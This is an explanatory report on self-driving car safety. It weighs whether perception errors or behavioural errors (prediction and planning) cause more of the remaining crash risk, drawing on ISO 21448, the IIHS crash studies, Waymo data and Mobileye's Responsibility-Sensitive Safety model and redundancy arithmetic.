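# Perception failures and behavioural failures in self-driving cars: how they are told apart, and which causes more of the remaining risk

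## What counts as a perception failure and what as a behavioural failure

The software in a self-driving car has two broad jobs, which are to build a picture of the surrounding street from sensor data and to choose a path and speed to suit that picture. An error in either job can cause a crash. For example, the car may hit a cyclist because she is missing from the picture, or because the software places her correctly but wrongly forecasts that she will ride straight on.

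Engineers disagree about which kind of failure causes more of the remaining risk. Many say they have largely solved perception and that behaviour in complex traffic is now the main problem. Others say that perception still limits safety, or that nobody can separate the two. They disagree partly about the facts and partly because they draw the line between perception and behaviour in different places.

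### From the sensors to the steering

After DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran its driverless-car contests in the mid-2000s, most of the industry settled on a chain of separate modules. *Autonomy 2.0* (Jain, Del Pero and colleagues, 2021) describes the three main ones: one identifies what is around the car, one predicts what is likely to happen next, and one plans what the car should do. An end-to-end system, which developers train as one network from sensor data to driving path, has no such visible divisions. A finer division of the chain has six steps, which the invented street scene below illustrates.

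A self-driving car is travelling at 11 metres per second, about 25 miles an hour. A cyclist 24 metres ahead is riding near the kerb at 5 metres per second. A delivery van is parked half in the lane 15 metres beyond her, so she will soon have to swing out around it. If the car holds its speed, it will reach her in four seconds, just as she is passing the van.

Sensing is the collection of data by cameras, radar, microphones and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Perception uses the data to estimate what is where and how it is moving, such as a cyclist travelling at a certain speed and a stationary van ahead of her. Scene interpretation works out what this means for driving. The van is parked, so it will not move off, and the lane beside it is too narrow for a bicycle and a car together. Prediction estimates what other road users will do next. The cyclist will probably pull out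 and might stop. Planning chooses the car's path and speed, and here the car should slow down and stay behind the cyclist until she has passed the van. Control turns the plan into steering and braking commands.

*Safety First for Automated Driving*, a 2019 industry white paper, has nearly the same order. It treats "interpretation and prediction" as one element, between merging sensor data and creating the driving plan.

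Every step can fail on this street:

| Step | What goes wrong | What a bystander sees |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Low sun washes out the camera image | The car does not slow down |
| Perception | The software merges cyclist and van into one stationary object | The car does not slow down |
| Scene interpretation | The software treats the van as traffic about to move off | The car does not slow down |
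| Prediction | The forecast has the cyclist continuing along the kerb | The car does not slow down |
| Planning | The forecast is right, but the plan accepts a gap of 30 centimetres | The car passes much too close |
| Control | The braking command goes out late | The car slows down too late |

Four of the six look alike to a bystander. *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (Wan, Huai and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about a real collision that killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. A description of the crash alone fits a missed detection, a failure to account for her movement, an overly aggressive decision or a control error. The car's internal data rule out a missed detection and a control error, but a wrong forecast of her path could still have started in the prediction module or in an earlier misclassification by perception.

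A display inside the car that shows what the software has detected can help tell perception failures from behavioural ones. Fu, Seemann and colleagues (2024), in *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems*, watched about ten hours of public road-test video from nine makes of system and compared the street with what the display showed. In one clip, the software detects and tracks a pedestrian correctly but fails to predict that the pedestrian will cross and does not slow down, so the human driver takes over. Without the display, a viewer could easily have mistaken this for a perception failure.

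An error in one module also does not, by itself, count as a failure of the car. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) starts from the premise that many perception errors never lead to a collision, and Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, explain why an error's duration matters so much. On the invented street, the car closes on the cyclist at 6 metres per second. If it fails to detect her for a tenth of a second, it loses 60 centimetres of a 24-metre gap and can make up for that by braking slightly harder. If it fails to detect her until the gap is 2 metres, it has to slow by 6 metres per second within those 2 metres. That takes a deceleration of 6² ÷ (2 × 2) = 9 metres per second squared, which is roughly the limit of tyres on dry road and leaves no allowance for reaction time.

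### Correcting one part at a time

How a failure looks does not establish its cause, so the usual test is to ask whether correcting one part alone would have prevented it. A failure counts as a perception failure if correct perception would have prevented it with the rest of the system unchanged, and as a behavioural failure if better prediction or planning would have prevented it with perception unchanged. A failure that starts with a washed-out camera image is a perception failure, because a correct estimate of the scene would have made up for the poor image.

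A crash can be both a perception failure and a behavioural failure. Suppose the software places a cyclist half a metre too close to the kerb, the planner leaves her a thin margin, and the car hits her. An accurate position would have prevented the crash, and so would a planner that left more room. Counts of the two kinds can therefore add up to more than the number of crashes, and "70% of crashes were behavioural" does not imply that perception caused only 30%.

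Both answers can also be no, for two reasons. First, the crash may have been unavoidable. The cyclist might skid on ice and fall 2 metres in front of the car, too close for any software to stop it in time. *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (2020) keeps only cases that a changed planner would have avoided, which excludes these. Second, both parts may be faulty, so that repairing one still leaves the other to cause the crash. For example, perception misses the cyclist, but even if it had detected her, the prediction module would have wrongly predicted that she would continue straight along the kerb. Both answers are also no for pure control errors.

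The test is more definite for perception than for behaviour. Perception can be checked against the true state of the scene, which engineers call ground truth. Czarnecki and Kuwajima point out that prediction and planning have no ground truth. A good prediction reflects the range of plausible futures, and a wrong one leaves out something likely. A plan is only better or worse by some chosen policy, so what counts as "better planning" depends on how good a planner one has in mind. A planner that passed every parked van at walking pace would prevent most collisions with unseen cyclists, and by that standard nearly every perception failure would also be a behavioural failure.

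It is fair to expect some caution of this kind. According to the white paper on BMW Group's site, the driving plan should allow for places where something may be out of sight, but always planning for the worst case brings its own risks. It makes sense to compare the planner with a competent one that still gets its passengers to their destinations, though people will disagree about how cautious a competent planner is.

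### Recordings and scenes that respond

The counterfactual question is hard to answer from a recording of the original drive. If the software had located the cyclist correctly, the car would have slowed and the driver behind it would have had to slow too, but the recording contains neither event.

Open-loop testing scores a plan against a recording, often by the distance between the planned path and the one the human driver took. Closed-loop testing lets the car act and the scene respond, usually in a simulator. Jain and colleagues describe a false collision that can occur when engineers replay a log to a new version of the software. If the new version drives more slowly than the old one did, the recorded car behind runs into it, because that car repeats its logged motion and doesn't brake in response.

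*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, attributes the disagreement between open-loop and closed-loop scores to how the tests are set up. An open-loop test puts the planner only in situations that the expert driver got into, not in those its own mistakes would have produced. Good alternatives also score lower if they differ from what the recorded driver did, such as waiting behind a cyclist when the driver went round her. Closed-loop scores have a weakness too, because they depend on the simulator and on details of the vehicle's controller.

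How much this matters depends on the score. According to *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026), the older distance measures show no reliable correlation with closed-loop driving. Newer open-loop scores that account for collisions and staying on the road have a rank correlation of 0.90 with it, though that figure is based on only eight driving methods. Part of the remaining gap may come from small deviations that compound, because each one leaves the car in a slightly worse position for the next decision.

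In a closed loop, the planner's output changes what the sensors pick up next, as *CriticalScenes* (2026) describes, and this is the important feature for telling perception failures from behavioural ones. A car that hangs back from the van gets a different view past it than a car that pulls up close. Open-loop tests are suited to checking whether a detector found the cyclist in a given camera frame, but they are a weak guide to whether the car would have hit her.

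### Where perception ends

When a cyclist raises an arm, everyone agrees that detecting a person with one arm out is perception. Classifications differ on whether reading the arm as a signal, and expecting her to move across, is perception or behaviour.

Wan and colleagues put prediction in a "sensing" stage, together with perception and localisation (working out the car's own position). This grouping is defensible because a forecast, like a detection, describes the world and leaves the choice of action to another module. Schwarting, Alonso-Mora and Rus (2018), in *Planning and Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, instead treat interaction with other road users as part of planning. They observe that most traditional planners take the forecast as given, even though real traffic is full of complex interactions. On the invented street, the cyclist's path may well depend on whether the car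 slows for her, so any forecast of it is incomplete until the car has a plan.

Where a study draws the line between perception and behaviour can change its result. Fu and colleagues sort errors into 16 types. They list a wrong predicted trajectory under "world model", next to missed objects, and a misread traffic sign under "traffic rule", next to violations of right of way. They also ran three driving systems through the same simulated crossroads. One of them, version 5.0 of Baidu's Apollo, produced nine errors: two missed objects, two errors of position or size, one wrong classification and four wrong predicted trajectories. All nine are perception errors if prediction counts as perception, but only five are if it counts as behaviour. These are small numbers from an old release and are weak evidence about cars on the road today, but the same ambiguity affects much larger tallies.

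Most classifications follow one of two conventions. Under the narrow convention, perception covers what objects are, where they are and how they are moving, while scene interpretation belongs to behaviour. Under the broad convention, perception also includes what things mean. If a car detects every cone in a row but still drives into the lane that the cones close off, the failure is behavioural under the narrow convention and perceptual under the broad one. Prediction counts as behaviour under both, because a car cannot detect the future. Where a finding depends on the convention, this report gives both answers.

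### Insufficiencies and triggering conditions

Safety engineers can avoid this dispute by using the vocabulary of ISO 21448, which ISO (2022), the international standards organisation, published as *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a failed component or a software crash. ISO 21448 covers insufficiencies, which can make a system behave dangerously even when it has no such fault. Insufficiencies are the more common problem, at least in testing. Fu and colleagues examined more than 2,500 disengagements (events in which a test vehicle leaves automated mode or its safety driver takes over) that companies reported to California for 2021. Insufficiencies accounted for five times as many as faults did.

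ISO distinguishes two kinds of functional insufficiency. An insufficiency of specification is a gap or mistake in what the designers asked for, such as the omission of an uncommon road sign. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as the range of a sensor. Neither does harm until a triggering condition, a specific feature of the situation, activates it. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The performance insufficiency is the system's poor accuracy, and the triggering condition is whatever about that sign and that road led to the mistake.

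On the street with the van, low sun behind a cyclist in dark clothes could be the triggering condition, and a weak detector could be the insufficiency. The detector's failure to report the cyclist would then be what ISO calls an output insufficiency, and the car's failure to brake would be the hazardous behaviour. The same terms apply to a prediction module that cannot cope with cyclists who swing out early. A multiple-point insufficiency leads to hazardous behaviour only in combination with an insufficiency in another element, as with the misplaced cyclist and the thin margin.

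ISO 21448 has separate clauses for verifying sensing, the planning algorithm and actuation, and another for the integrated system. It gives less guidance on how to divide responsibility for a failure among the components. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) argues that the standard suggests breaking a risk target for the whole vehicle down into targets for components but does not explain clearly how to do it.

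### The risk that remains

ISO defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Similarly, the remaining risk of a deployed system is the expected harm per mile that it still causes or fails to avoid, calculated by multiplying the frequency of each type of failure by its severity and adding the results. Frequency alone can be misleading. For example, if needless hesitation leads to a minor bump (1 unit of harm) every 100,000 miles and a missed pedestrian leads to a death (1,000 units) every 20 million miles, the bumps are 200 times as common but the deaths carry five times the risk.

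Any such sum holds only within a stated operational design domain, ISO's term for the conditions under which a system is designed to work. A detector that fails in low sun adds nothing to the risk of a service that runs only at night. The shares of risk may also change when the same software is used in another city or on freeways.

Whether a missed object leads to harm also depends on who is monitoring the road. ISO adopts the scale of driving automation from the engineering body SAE, which runs from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2 (driver assistance), the system steers, accelerates and brakes, while the driver monitors the surroundings and has to step in when needed. If the system misses a cyclist, she is injured only if the driver misses her too. At Level 3, the system does the monitoring, but a person must be ready to take over. At Level 4, the system handles all the driving within its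 domain, including its own failures, so nobody in the car has to catch its mistakes.

*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) argues that a driverless system is, by default, responsible for making sure the car stays within its operating domain. The software therefore also has to recognise when, for example, fog has become too thick to continue. Crash records from driver assistance reflect both the limits of the software and the inattention of drivers, so the balance of causes in them may not hold for a car with nobody at the wheel.

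## The case that behaviour is the main remaining problem

By about 2020, prominent engineers were saying that behaviour was harder than perception, reversing an earlier view. Motional (2021), a robotaxi developer, had looked at its competitors' work in 2018 and found that they focused mostly on perception. Planning seemed more manageable. According to Jain and colleagues, people believed that a car with very accurate perception might drive as well as a person by following hand-written rules.

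### How the claim developed

In about 2020, Ross interviewed Gill Pratt, chief executive of Toyota Research Institute, for *The Masterminds Behind Toyota's Self-Driving Cars*. Pratt divided the software into perception, prediction and planning, and said that "the one that by far is the most problematic is prediction." He gave the example of a human driver who sees a mother holding a child's hand at a street corner. The driver is fairly sure that they won't cross against the light, but would be much less sure about two teenagers with skateboards. Drivers can judge this because they understand people, without having studied 100,000 examples. Pratt described deep learning as high-performance pattern matching, which could imitate such a judgement only if engineers knew to train for it.

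Three companies published related arguments in the summer of 2021. In June, Motional announced nuPlan, a dataset for training and testing planners, and called planning "perhaps one of the final frontiers" of automated driving. In July, Jain and colleagues, then at Lyft, wrote that machine learning had largely taken over perception and prediction, while planning still relied on rules. In August, Hawke, E and colleagues (2021) made the strongest claim in *Reimagining an autonomous vehicle*, written for the British company Wayve. They wrote, "We can perceive almost anything desired," and named behaviour prediction and planning as the limiting factor. As evidence, they cited the many papers and datasets on motion prediction that research groups had published since 2018. Those publications show which problems researchers considered unsolved, but they don't measure how often cars fail.

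Executives were still making similar statements in 2026. In March, Dmitri Dolgov, co-chief executive of Waymo, said on the podcast Cheeky Pint, "What makes driving hard is also this multi-agent social interactive part of it." He compared driving to a conversation in body language, in which one car's move affects a second road user and then a third, and earlier events matter. Amnon Shashua, head of the driving-technology company Mobileye, makes much the same point in Techtime's *Mobileye Develops a "Social Intelligence" Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems*.

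According to New India Abroad, Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy told a conference in January 2026, "The self-driving problem is not a sensor problem, it's an AI problem." He meant that cameras already collect enough information and that the software has to extract more of it. Much of that software handles perception, so his remark is not a claim that behaviour is the main remaining problem.

Dolgov did not call perception solved. According to Carscoops' *Musk Called Lidar A Fool's Errand* (2026), he thinks weak sensing makes safety gains level off too early. When the podcast's host asked what transfers least well to new places, Dolgov named winter weather, which requires heated, clean sensors and good control on slippery roads.

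Most of these statements are about what makes self-driving cars hard to build, not what makes them dangerous. Hawke and colleagues said the industry had not expanded because its software had limited ability to cope with new situations. A car that hesitates at every busy junction is a poor product, but it may hurt nobody. The statements are good evidence that experienced developers found behaviour difficult, but much weaker evidence about how much of the remaining risk it causes.

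### Why behaviour might improve more slowly

The argument that behaviour is the main remaining problem has four premises. Detection improves steadily as developers label more data, but good behaviour has no single correct label. Other people's reactions depend on what the car does, and examples of rare interactions are hard to collect. If all four premises are right, perception should keep getting better while behaviour lags behind.

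Detection suits machine learning because people can give the software the right answers by drawing a box round each cyclist in recorded images. Motional reported that the leading method for detecting bicycles had improved fourfold in three years, at least under certain circumstances. But even in 2021, a car's perception depended heavily on its sensors. Jain and colleagues listed scores for detecting cars on KITTI, a standard benchmark, that ranged from 22% for a single camera to 75% for high-definition lidar. Such scores also average over many ordinary objects, whereas much of the danger may come from a few that the software misses for seconds at a time. Steady progress on benchmarks supports the view that everyday detection is no longer the bottleneck, but it is weak evidence about rare misses.

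Hawke and colleagues give a second reason for thinking that further improvements in perception would help little. They argue that a slightly more accurate picture of the street would not help a human observer judge how the car should drive. This is plausible when the picture already includes every relevant road user, but the argument fails when someone is missing from it, such as a cyclist.

The second step, that people react to the car, makes prediction harder in a way that more data does not automatically fix. Suppose that in a set of recordings, the cyclist approaching a parked van always waits when the driver behind keeps up speed and always pulls out when the driver slows, and that nine drivers in ten keep up speed. A prediction module that ignores the car's own plan will learn that cyclists pull out 10% of the time. But if the car slows, the true probability is 100%, and a planner that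 relies on the 10% may speed up again just as she moves across. The planner needs P(cyclist pulls out | car's action), the probability given what the car does, but the module has learned only P(cyclist pulls out). For this reason, Hawke and colleagues conclude that an isolated prediction system will always contain some error.

How much harm this causes is less clear, because a car can avoid many difficult interactions by giving way. Pratt expected driverless cars to work first at low speeds in cities, as street trolleys do, because people learn that such vehicles may stop unexpectedly. Excessive caution mostly causes delays, although a sudden stop can get the car hit from behind. Interactions are more dangerous when the car gives way too late, for example when another vehicle cuts across several lanes of a freeway.

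The third step concerns labels. Nobody can draw a box round the right way to pass a cyclist. In the planners that Jain and colleagues describe, engineers write a cost function, a formula that scores each possible path, and the car takes the path with the lowest cost. A simple version might be:

cost = *a* × (harshness of acceleration) + *b* × (closeness to others) + *c* × (rule-breaking)

Engineers have to choose the weights *a*, *b* and *c*, which set how much each term counts. New situations need new terms and weights, and Jain and colleagues say that retuning for a new city can take person-years.

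Learning from human drivers avoids some of this work. In Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, Elluswamy says that Tesla's software learns subtle value judgements from real driving. Dolgov agrees that imitation works well in normal conditions, but says it is not enough for driving without a human supervisor. Waymo's software is also trained in simulation, where a separate model called the critic rates its driving. People still have to decide what the critic should reward. Dolgov's example of a hard judgement is double-parking, which a car should generally avoid but which may be acceptable for a quick drop-off.

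The lack of a correct answer affects comfort and convenience more than injuries. Reasonable people disagree about double-parking, but almost everyone agrees that a car should not hit a pedestrian, and a simulator can detect a collision without a human label. In *IIHS is wrong* (2020), Templeton argued that planning was among the easier parts of the problem because developers can run a simulated car through dangerous situations millions of times a day. The lack of a correct answer does affect safety when the car has to trade caution against progress, such as when it chooses how fast to pass a row of parked cars.

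The fourth step is that the public datasets of the time contained few examples of rare events. Jain and colleagues put the US crash rate at roughly five per million miles and estimated that observing the full range of rare events would take hundreds of millions of miles, far more than those datasets held. Motional's nuPlan contained 1,500 hours of driving, and Motional said the dataset would cover extreme situations that drivers meet only once in 1,000 hours. At that rate, it would hold one or two examples of each.

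Strange objects are also rare, so rarity alone does not show that behaviour is the main remaining problem. Pratt mentioned a mattress falling off the roof of a car, which could make a detector fail as easily as a planner. However, recordings of strange objects are more reusable than recordings of interactions. Footage of the mattress can test a new detector whatever the new software would do next, but the people in footage of an interaction cannot react to a different choice by the car. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) gives this as the reason for using simulated traffic that reacts to the car.

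Rare events are a smaller obstacle than they were in 2021, at least for the largest companies. Waymo's cars were driving more than 4 million driverless miles a week by March 2026, so they would meet a once-in-10-million-miles event about every two and a half weeks. Mobileye trains its driving policy by self-play, in which simulated cars, pedestrians and buses learn by interacting with one another. The simulation represents what the car has sensed and doesn't need realistic images, so it can produce unusual interactions with little computing power. Behaviour may therefore now be easier to practise in simulation than perception, if the simulated people act like real ones.

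Pratt's point about understanding people is also weaker now. In 2020, he said that nobody knew how to build an AI that thinks. Waymo now uses vision-language models, which learn from images and text, to help interpret scenes such as a police officer directing traffic by hand at a collision. (Misreading the officer would be a behavioural failure under the narrow convention and a perception failure under the broad one.) Dolgov says the general knowledge in these models lets the software handle some new tasks with few or no examples. According to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Tesla, Wayve and Waabi go further and describe their end-to-end systems as capable of humanlike reasoning.

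The argument that behaviour is the main remaining problem is strongest on interaction, and weaker than it first appears on labels and rarity. A direct test would be to give a planner perfect input and count how often it still crashed. Human drivers are a rough substitute for that test, because they usually perceive the road well but still crash.

### What human crashes suggest

In June 2020 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, published an analysis of such crashes, *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?* (Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby, 2020). It asked how many crashes would remain if cars perceived the road better than people but otherwise made the same mistakes. *Challenging common assumptions around autonomous vehicles to maximize safety* (Mueller, 2022) gives the sample as 5,471 police-reported crashes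 from 2005 to 2007. In each, someone had called the emergency medical services and at least one vehicle needed towing.

The researchers read the case files and sorted the drivers' errors into five types. IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) gives the examples below.

| Type of error | Examples | Share of all crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing and perceiving | Distraction, poor visibility, noticing a hazard too late | 23% involved only this type |
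| Incapacitation | Alcohol, drugs, illness, falling asleep | 10% |
| Planning and deciding | Speeding, aggressive driving, following too closely | 41% |
| Execution and performance | A wrong or inadequate evasive manoeuvre | 23% |
| Predicting | Misjudging a gap or what someone else will do | 17% |

The shares for predicting, planning and execution overlap because many crashes have several causes. In one case Mueller describes, a car skidded on standing water at a bend and hit a utility pole. The investigators gave the bald rear tyres as the immediate reason and listed the wet road and excessive speed for the conditions as associated factors.

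For its headline result, IIHS assumed that all vehicles would drive themselves and make the same choices about risk as human drivers. It also assumed that they would prevent all crashes due only to sensing and perceiving errors (23%) and all those involving an incapacitated driver (10%). On those assumptions, 67% of crashes could remain after the other 33% are prevented.

That calculation probably understates what better perception would achieve. Suppose a driver is speeding and looking at a phone when the car in front brakes. She might have stopped in time if she had been watching the road, so the crash could be both a perception failure and a behavioural one under the usual counterfactual test. IIHS counts it in the 67% because perception was not the only error.

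The industry objected to a different assumption. On the day the study was published, Partners for Automated Vehicle Education (PAVE, 2020) replied that developers can program their cars never to speed or break traffic laws. The study attributed 38% of crashes to those behaviours. PAVE added this to the 34% it understood IIHS to consider preventable, for a total of 72%.

PAVE's sum is somewhat too high. Mueller's breakdown of planning errors lists speeding in 23% of crashes, illegal manoeuvres in 15%, following too closely in 3% and other aggressive driving in 3%. These add up to 44%, but only 41% of crashes involved any planning error, so some crashes fall into more than one category. Obeying the speed limit also would not always prevent a crash if the car then swerved the wrong way. Bellon's *Autonomous Vehicle Firms Dispute Insurance Study's Low Estimate of Crash Prevention* reports that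 PAVE itself called working out crash avoidance rates "fundamentally speculative".

IIHS and PAVE disagree less than one might expect from their estimates. IIHS said that self-driving cars might prevent only a third of crashes if they drive too much like people, but could do better if designers put safety ahead of speed and convenience. PAVE said that its members already intended to do so. The remaining dispute is over whether companies will keep putting safety first when passengers want to arrive sooner. Both estimates assume excellent perception, so the whole gap between 34% and 72% comes from how the cars behave. This gap is the study's best support for the behavioural view, because it shows how much still depends on the driving policy when perception is good.

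### Why human errors are only an analogy

The IIHS study's calculation assumes that a machine's perception doesn't fail, so the study doesn't measure how often it does. Human and machine errors also have different causes. People often miss hazards because they are looking elsewhere. Templeton notes that a self-driving car looks in all directions all the time but can still miss something because its software is not robust enough. Wolfram Burgard, Pratt's colleague at Toyota, gave the example of telling a real person from one painted on the side of a truck, which human drivers seldom find difficult.

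The balance among behavioural errors may differ just as much. Speeding is the largest single item in Mueller's breakdown of planning errors, and it is among the easiest for a developer to rule out. Templeton thought most developers would call prediction the hard part, and planning and execution the easiest. Yet prediction errors figured in only 17% of the human crashes, perhaps because people are good at guessing what others will do. A machine could therefore make far fewer planning errors than a human driver but more prediction errors. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Deployment*, Shetty, Tavafoghi and colleagues expect automation to eliminate many crashes caused by impaired, distracted or reckless drivers, but are unsure about crashes for which no driver is directly responsible.

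IIHS has since studied real driverless cars. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's crashes over about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024 with those of human drivers in the same areas. It counted only crashes that a reasonable person would report to the police, and found that Waymo's rate was 68% lower. This is about twice the reduction that IIHS had attributed to better perception and freedom from incapacitation, which suggests that Waymo's cars also avoid many human errors of judgement. The two reductions are only loosely comparable, because the 2020 scenario had no human drivers left on the road, while the 2026 study includes milder crashes, excludes freeways and covers one company.

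The improvement also varied with the type of crash. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. These figures are based on 2 and 13 crashes, and the 40% difference could be due to chance. The type of crash also isn't enough to identify the fault. A car might be hit from behind because it braked for an obstacle that wasn't there (a perception failure), because it braked too hard for a real pedestrian (a behavioural failure), or because the driver behind wasn't paying attention while the car waited at a red light.

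## The case that perception still limits safety

A planner can respond only to what the software has detected. If the software misses the cyclist approaching the parked van, the planner treats the lane as empty and holds its speed. Better predictions of how cyclists behave would not help, because the software has no cyclist to apply them to. Prediction errors leave more room for recovery. If the software detects her but wrongly predicts that she will stay near the kerb, it is still tracking her position, and the car may be able to brake once she starts to move out.

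Planning software can allow for some gaps in perception. It can slow the car beside a van that hides the pavement, or in fog if the system recognises the fog. But nothing prompts it to slow down when the perception system wrongly classifies the road as clear with high confidence. Such errors are rare in a good system, but it is hard to prove that they are rare enough.

### Why rare misses are hard to count

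Engineers can spot many behavioural errors because the car brakes sharply, a passenger complains or a safety driver takes over. Missing an object usually has no consequence, so engineers learn of it only if they compare the software's output with what was really there.

Showing that misses are rare also takes a lot of driving. Suppose a system has a dangerous miss with probability *p* in each hour. The chance that it drives *N* hours without one is (1 − *p*)^*N*, or roughly e^(−*pN*), which falls to 5% when *pN* reaches about 3. To be 95% confident that a system has less than one dangerous miss per million hours on average, testers therefore need about three million hours without one.

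Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, estimated what a direct test of perception would cost in Germany under the most favourable of the assumptions they considered. They started from one death per 250 million kilometres of human driving. Checking one camera frame every 10 metres over that distance gives 25 billion frames. They multiplied this by 3 for statistical confidence, by 10 for a machine ten times safer than a person, and by 2 because they allotted perception only half of the acceptable risk. The result is 1.5 trillion frames. If workers on the minimum wage took five minutes to label each one, the labelling would cost about €1.2 trillion, a third of Germany's annual output.

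Automatic labelling, which Waymo now uses, makes such a test much cheaper. But an automatic labeller may miss the same objects as the car, in which case the test would count the car's miss as correct. The estimate also assumes that perception accounts for half the risk, so it shows how hard it is to bound perception errors but doesn't measure how many deaths they cause.

### Mobileye's formal rules

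Mobileye has gone further than most companies in arguing that perception limits safety. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed to remove planning entirely from the statistical validation of safety. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns the unwritten rules of careful driving into formulas that a planner must obey.

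*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (Weast, 2020), written for Mobileye's owner Intel, lists five rules for a self-driving car. The car must not hit the vehicle in front or cut in recklessly. It must give way when another driver wrongly takes its right of way, and be cautious where its view is limited. It must also avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another.

The rule about the vehicle in front requires a minimum gap:

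gap = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² ÷ (2*b*) − *u*² ÷ (2*B*)

Here *v* is the car's speed and *u* the speed of the vehicle in front. The car takes *ρ* seconds to respond, may accelerate at up to *a* during that time, and then brakes at a rate of at least *b*. *B* is the hardest braking it must expect from the vehicle in front. If both are travelling at 11 metres per second, with *ρ* = 0.5 seconds, *a* = 2, *b* = 4 and *B* = 8 metres per second squared, the gap must be at least 16 metres.

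The formula assumes the worst that the driver in front could reasonably do, so it does not require a forecast of what that driver will probably do. Mobileye regards predicting human behaviour as unmanageable, and aims for "zero events" from its driving policy. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if every road user followed the rules, there would be no collisions. A car that follows the rules among ordinary drivers can still get hit, but it should cause a crash only through a hardware fault, a software bug or a sensing mistake. Weast sets vehicle faults aside and concludes that, as long as others behave within the assumed limits, only sensing failures could lead to a safety incident.

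The proof does not protect against bad input. If perception estimates that the vehicle ahead is 8 metres farther away than it is, the planner applies the formula correctly and still follows too closely. If perception misses the vehicle, the planner cannot calculate a gap.

However, the guarantee concerns blame, and remaining risk includes harm that the car fails to avoid. Suppose the vehicle in front hits a stationary lorry and stops far more abruptly than *B* allows for. A car following at exactly 16 metres may run into it without having broken any rule. A larger gap would have prevented the crash, so by the counterfactual test this is a behavioural failure. Designers do not assume the worst imaginable braking because, as Weast explains, the car would always have to leave enough room in case the vehicle ahead had a racing car's brakes, which would hold up traffic and annoy other drivers.

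Mobileye also defines sensing broadly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues include traffic-light colour, cones marking a construction area and police activity in what the sensing system must report. Some of the errors that remain after RSS would therefore count as behavioural under the narrow convention. Their argument is about how failures should divide in a car built to their design, and is not a measurement of how they divide in cars on the road.

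Mobileye's position has since shifted a little. In *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) wrote that a low failure rate is critical but not sufficient. They said the developer must also eliminate unreasonable risk and be open about which risks it considers unreasonable, which makes the choice of driving policy part of the safety case again. This fits better with Shashua's emphasis on the social side of driving, since a car can obey RSS and still drive too cautiously to merge.

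### Multiplying small probabilities

Planning aside, Mobileye still has to show that dangerous sensing mistakes are rare enough. Its 2017 target was one fatal accident per billion hours, a thousandth of the human rate. By the calculation above, testing for that rate directly would take about three billion failure-free hours.

Mobileye's answer is to use separate subsystems. As Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) describes, one builds its picture of the street from cameras alone and another from radar and lidar alone, and the company ran separate test fleets to develop them. Suppose each has a dangerous miss once in 30,000 hours. If the misses are independent, the chance that both occur in the same hour is:

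(1 ÷ 30,000) × (1 ÷ 30,000) = 1 ÷ 900,000,000

The product of the subsystems' failure probabilities is close to one in a billion, and each subsystem needs only about 90,000 failure-free hours of testing. A hundred cars driving ten hours a day would complete those hours in three months. If misses are independent and last a few seconds, the product overstates the danger, because two misses in the same hour would rarely overlap.

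A less strict target makes the task easier still. *Intel outlines AV limits of perception* (Spencer, 2021) reports that Shashua put the human rate at one at-fault crash per 50,000 hours of driving. A fleet of 50,000 cars that did no better would cause a crash every hour, so he wanted a system 1,000 times better. Two independent subsystems would meet that target if each failed about once in 7,000 hours.

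If the car brakes whenever either subsystem reports an obstacle, it misses an object only when both subsystems miss it, but it also brakes for every false alarm from either one. Weast considers false alarms mainly uncomfortable, as long as drivers behind keep a safe distance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider them more serious because hard braking at speed can get the car hit from behind. They propose using three subsystems and a majority vote, so that a dangerous miss or false alarm occurs only if two subsystems are wrong at the same time.

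Three subsystems form three pairs, so if each subsystem misses with probability *p*, the chance that at least two miss together is at most 3*cp*², where *c* allows for some dependence between them and equals 1 when they are independent. Adding the same amount for false alarms gives 6*cp*². If the subsystems are independent, each may make each type of error only once in about 77,000 hours. BMW's Personal Pilot L3, a Level 3 system, has a similar arrangement. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, it switches to a fallback path when checks based on two or more individual sensor channels find a violation.

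All of this depends on how nearly independent the misses are. For two subsystems with the same miss rate *p* and a correlation of *r* between their misses, the probability that both miss is *p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*). When *p* is tiny, even a small *r* dominates the sum:

| Correlation between misses (*r*) | Both miss about once in |
|---|---|
| 0 | 900 million hours |
| 0.001 | 29 million hours |
| 0.01 | 3 million hours |
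| 0.1 | 300,000 hours |
| 0.6 | 50,000 hours |

Gottschalk and colleagues tested whether neural networks make independent errors on simple image-recognition tasks. Even networks with different designs, training data and starting weights made errors with a correlation close to 0.60. Training them to err independently could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks worse. Giving them different simulated sensors worked better, but not well enough to achieve the full reduction in test data that independent errors would allow.

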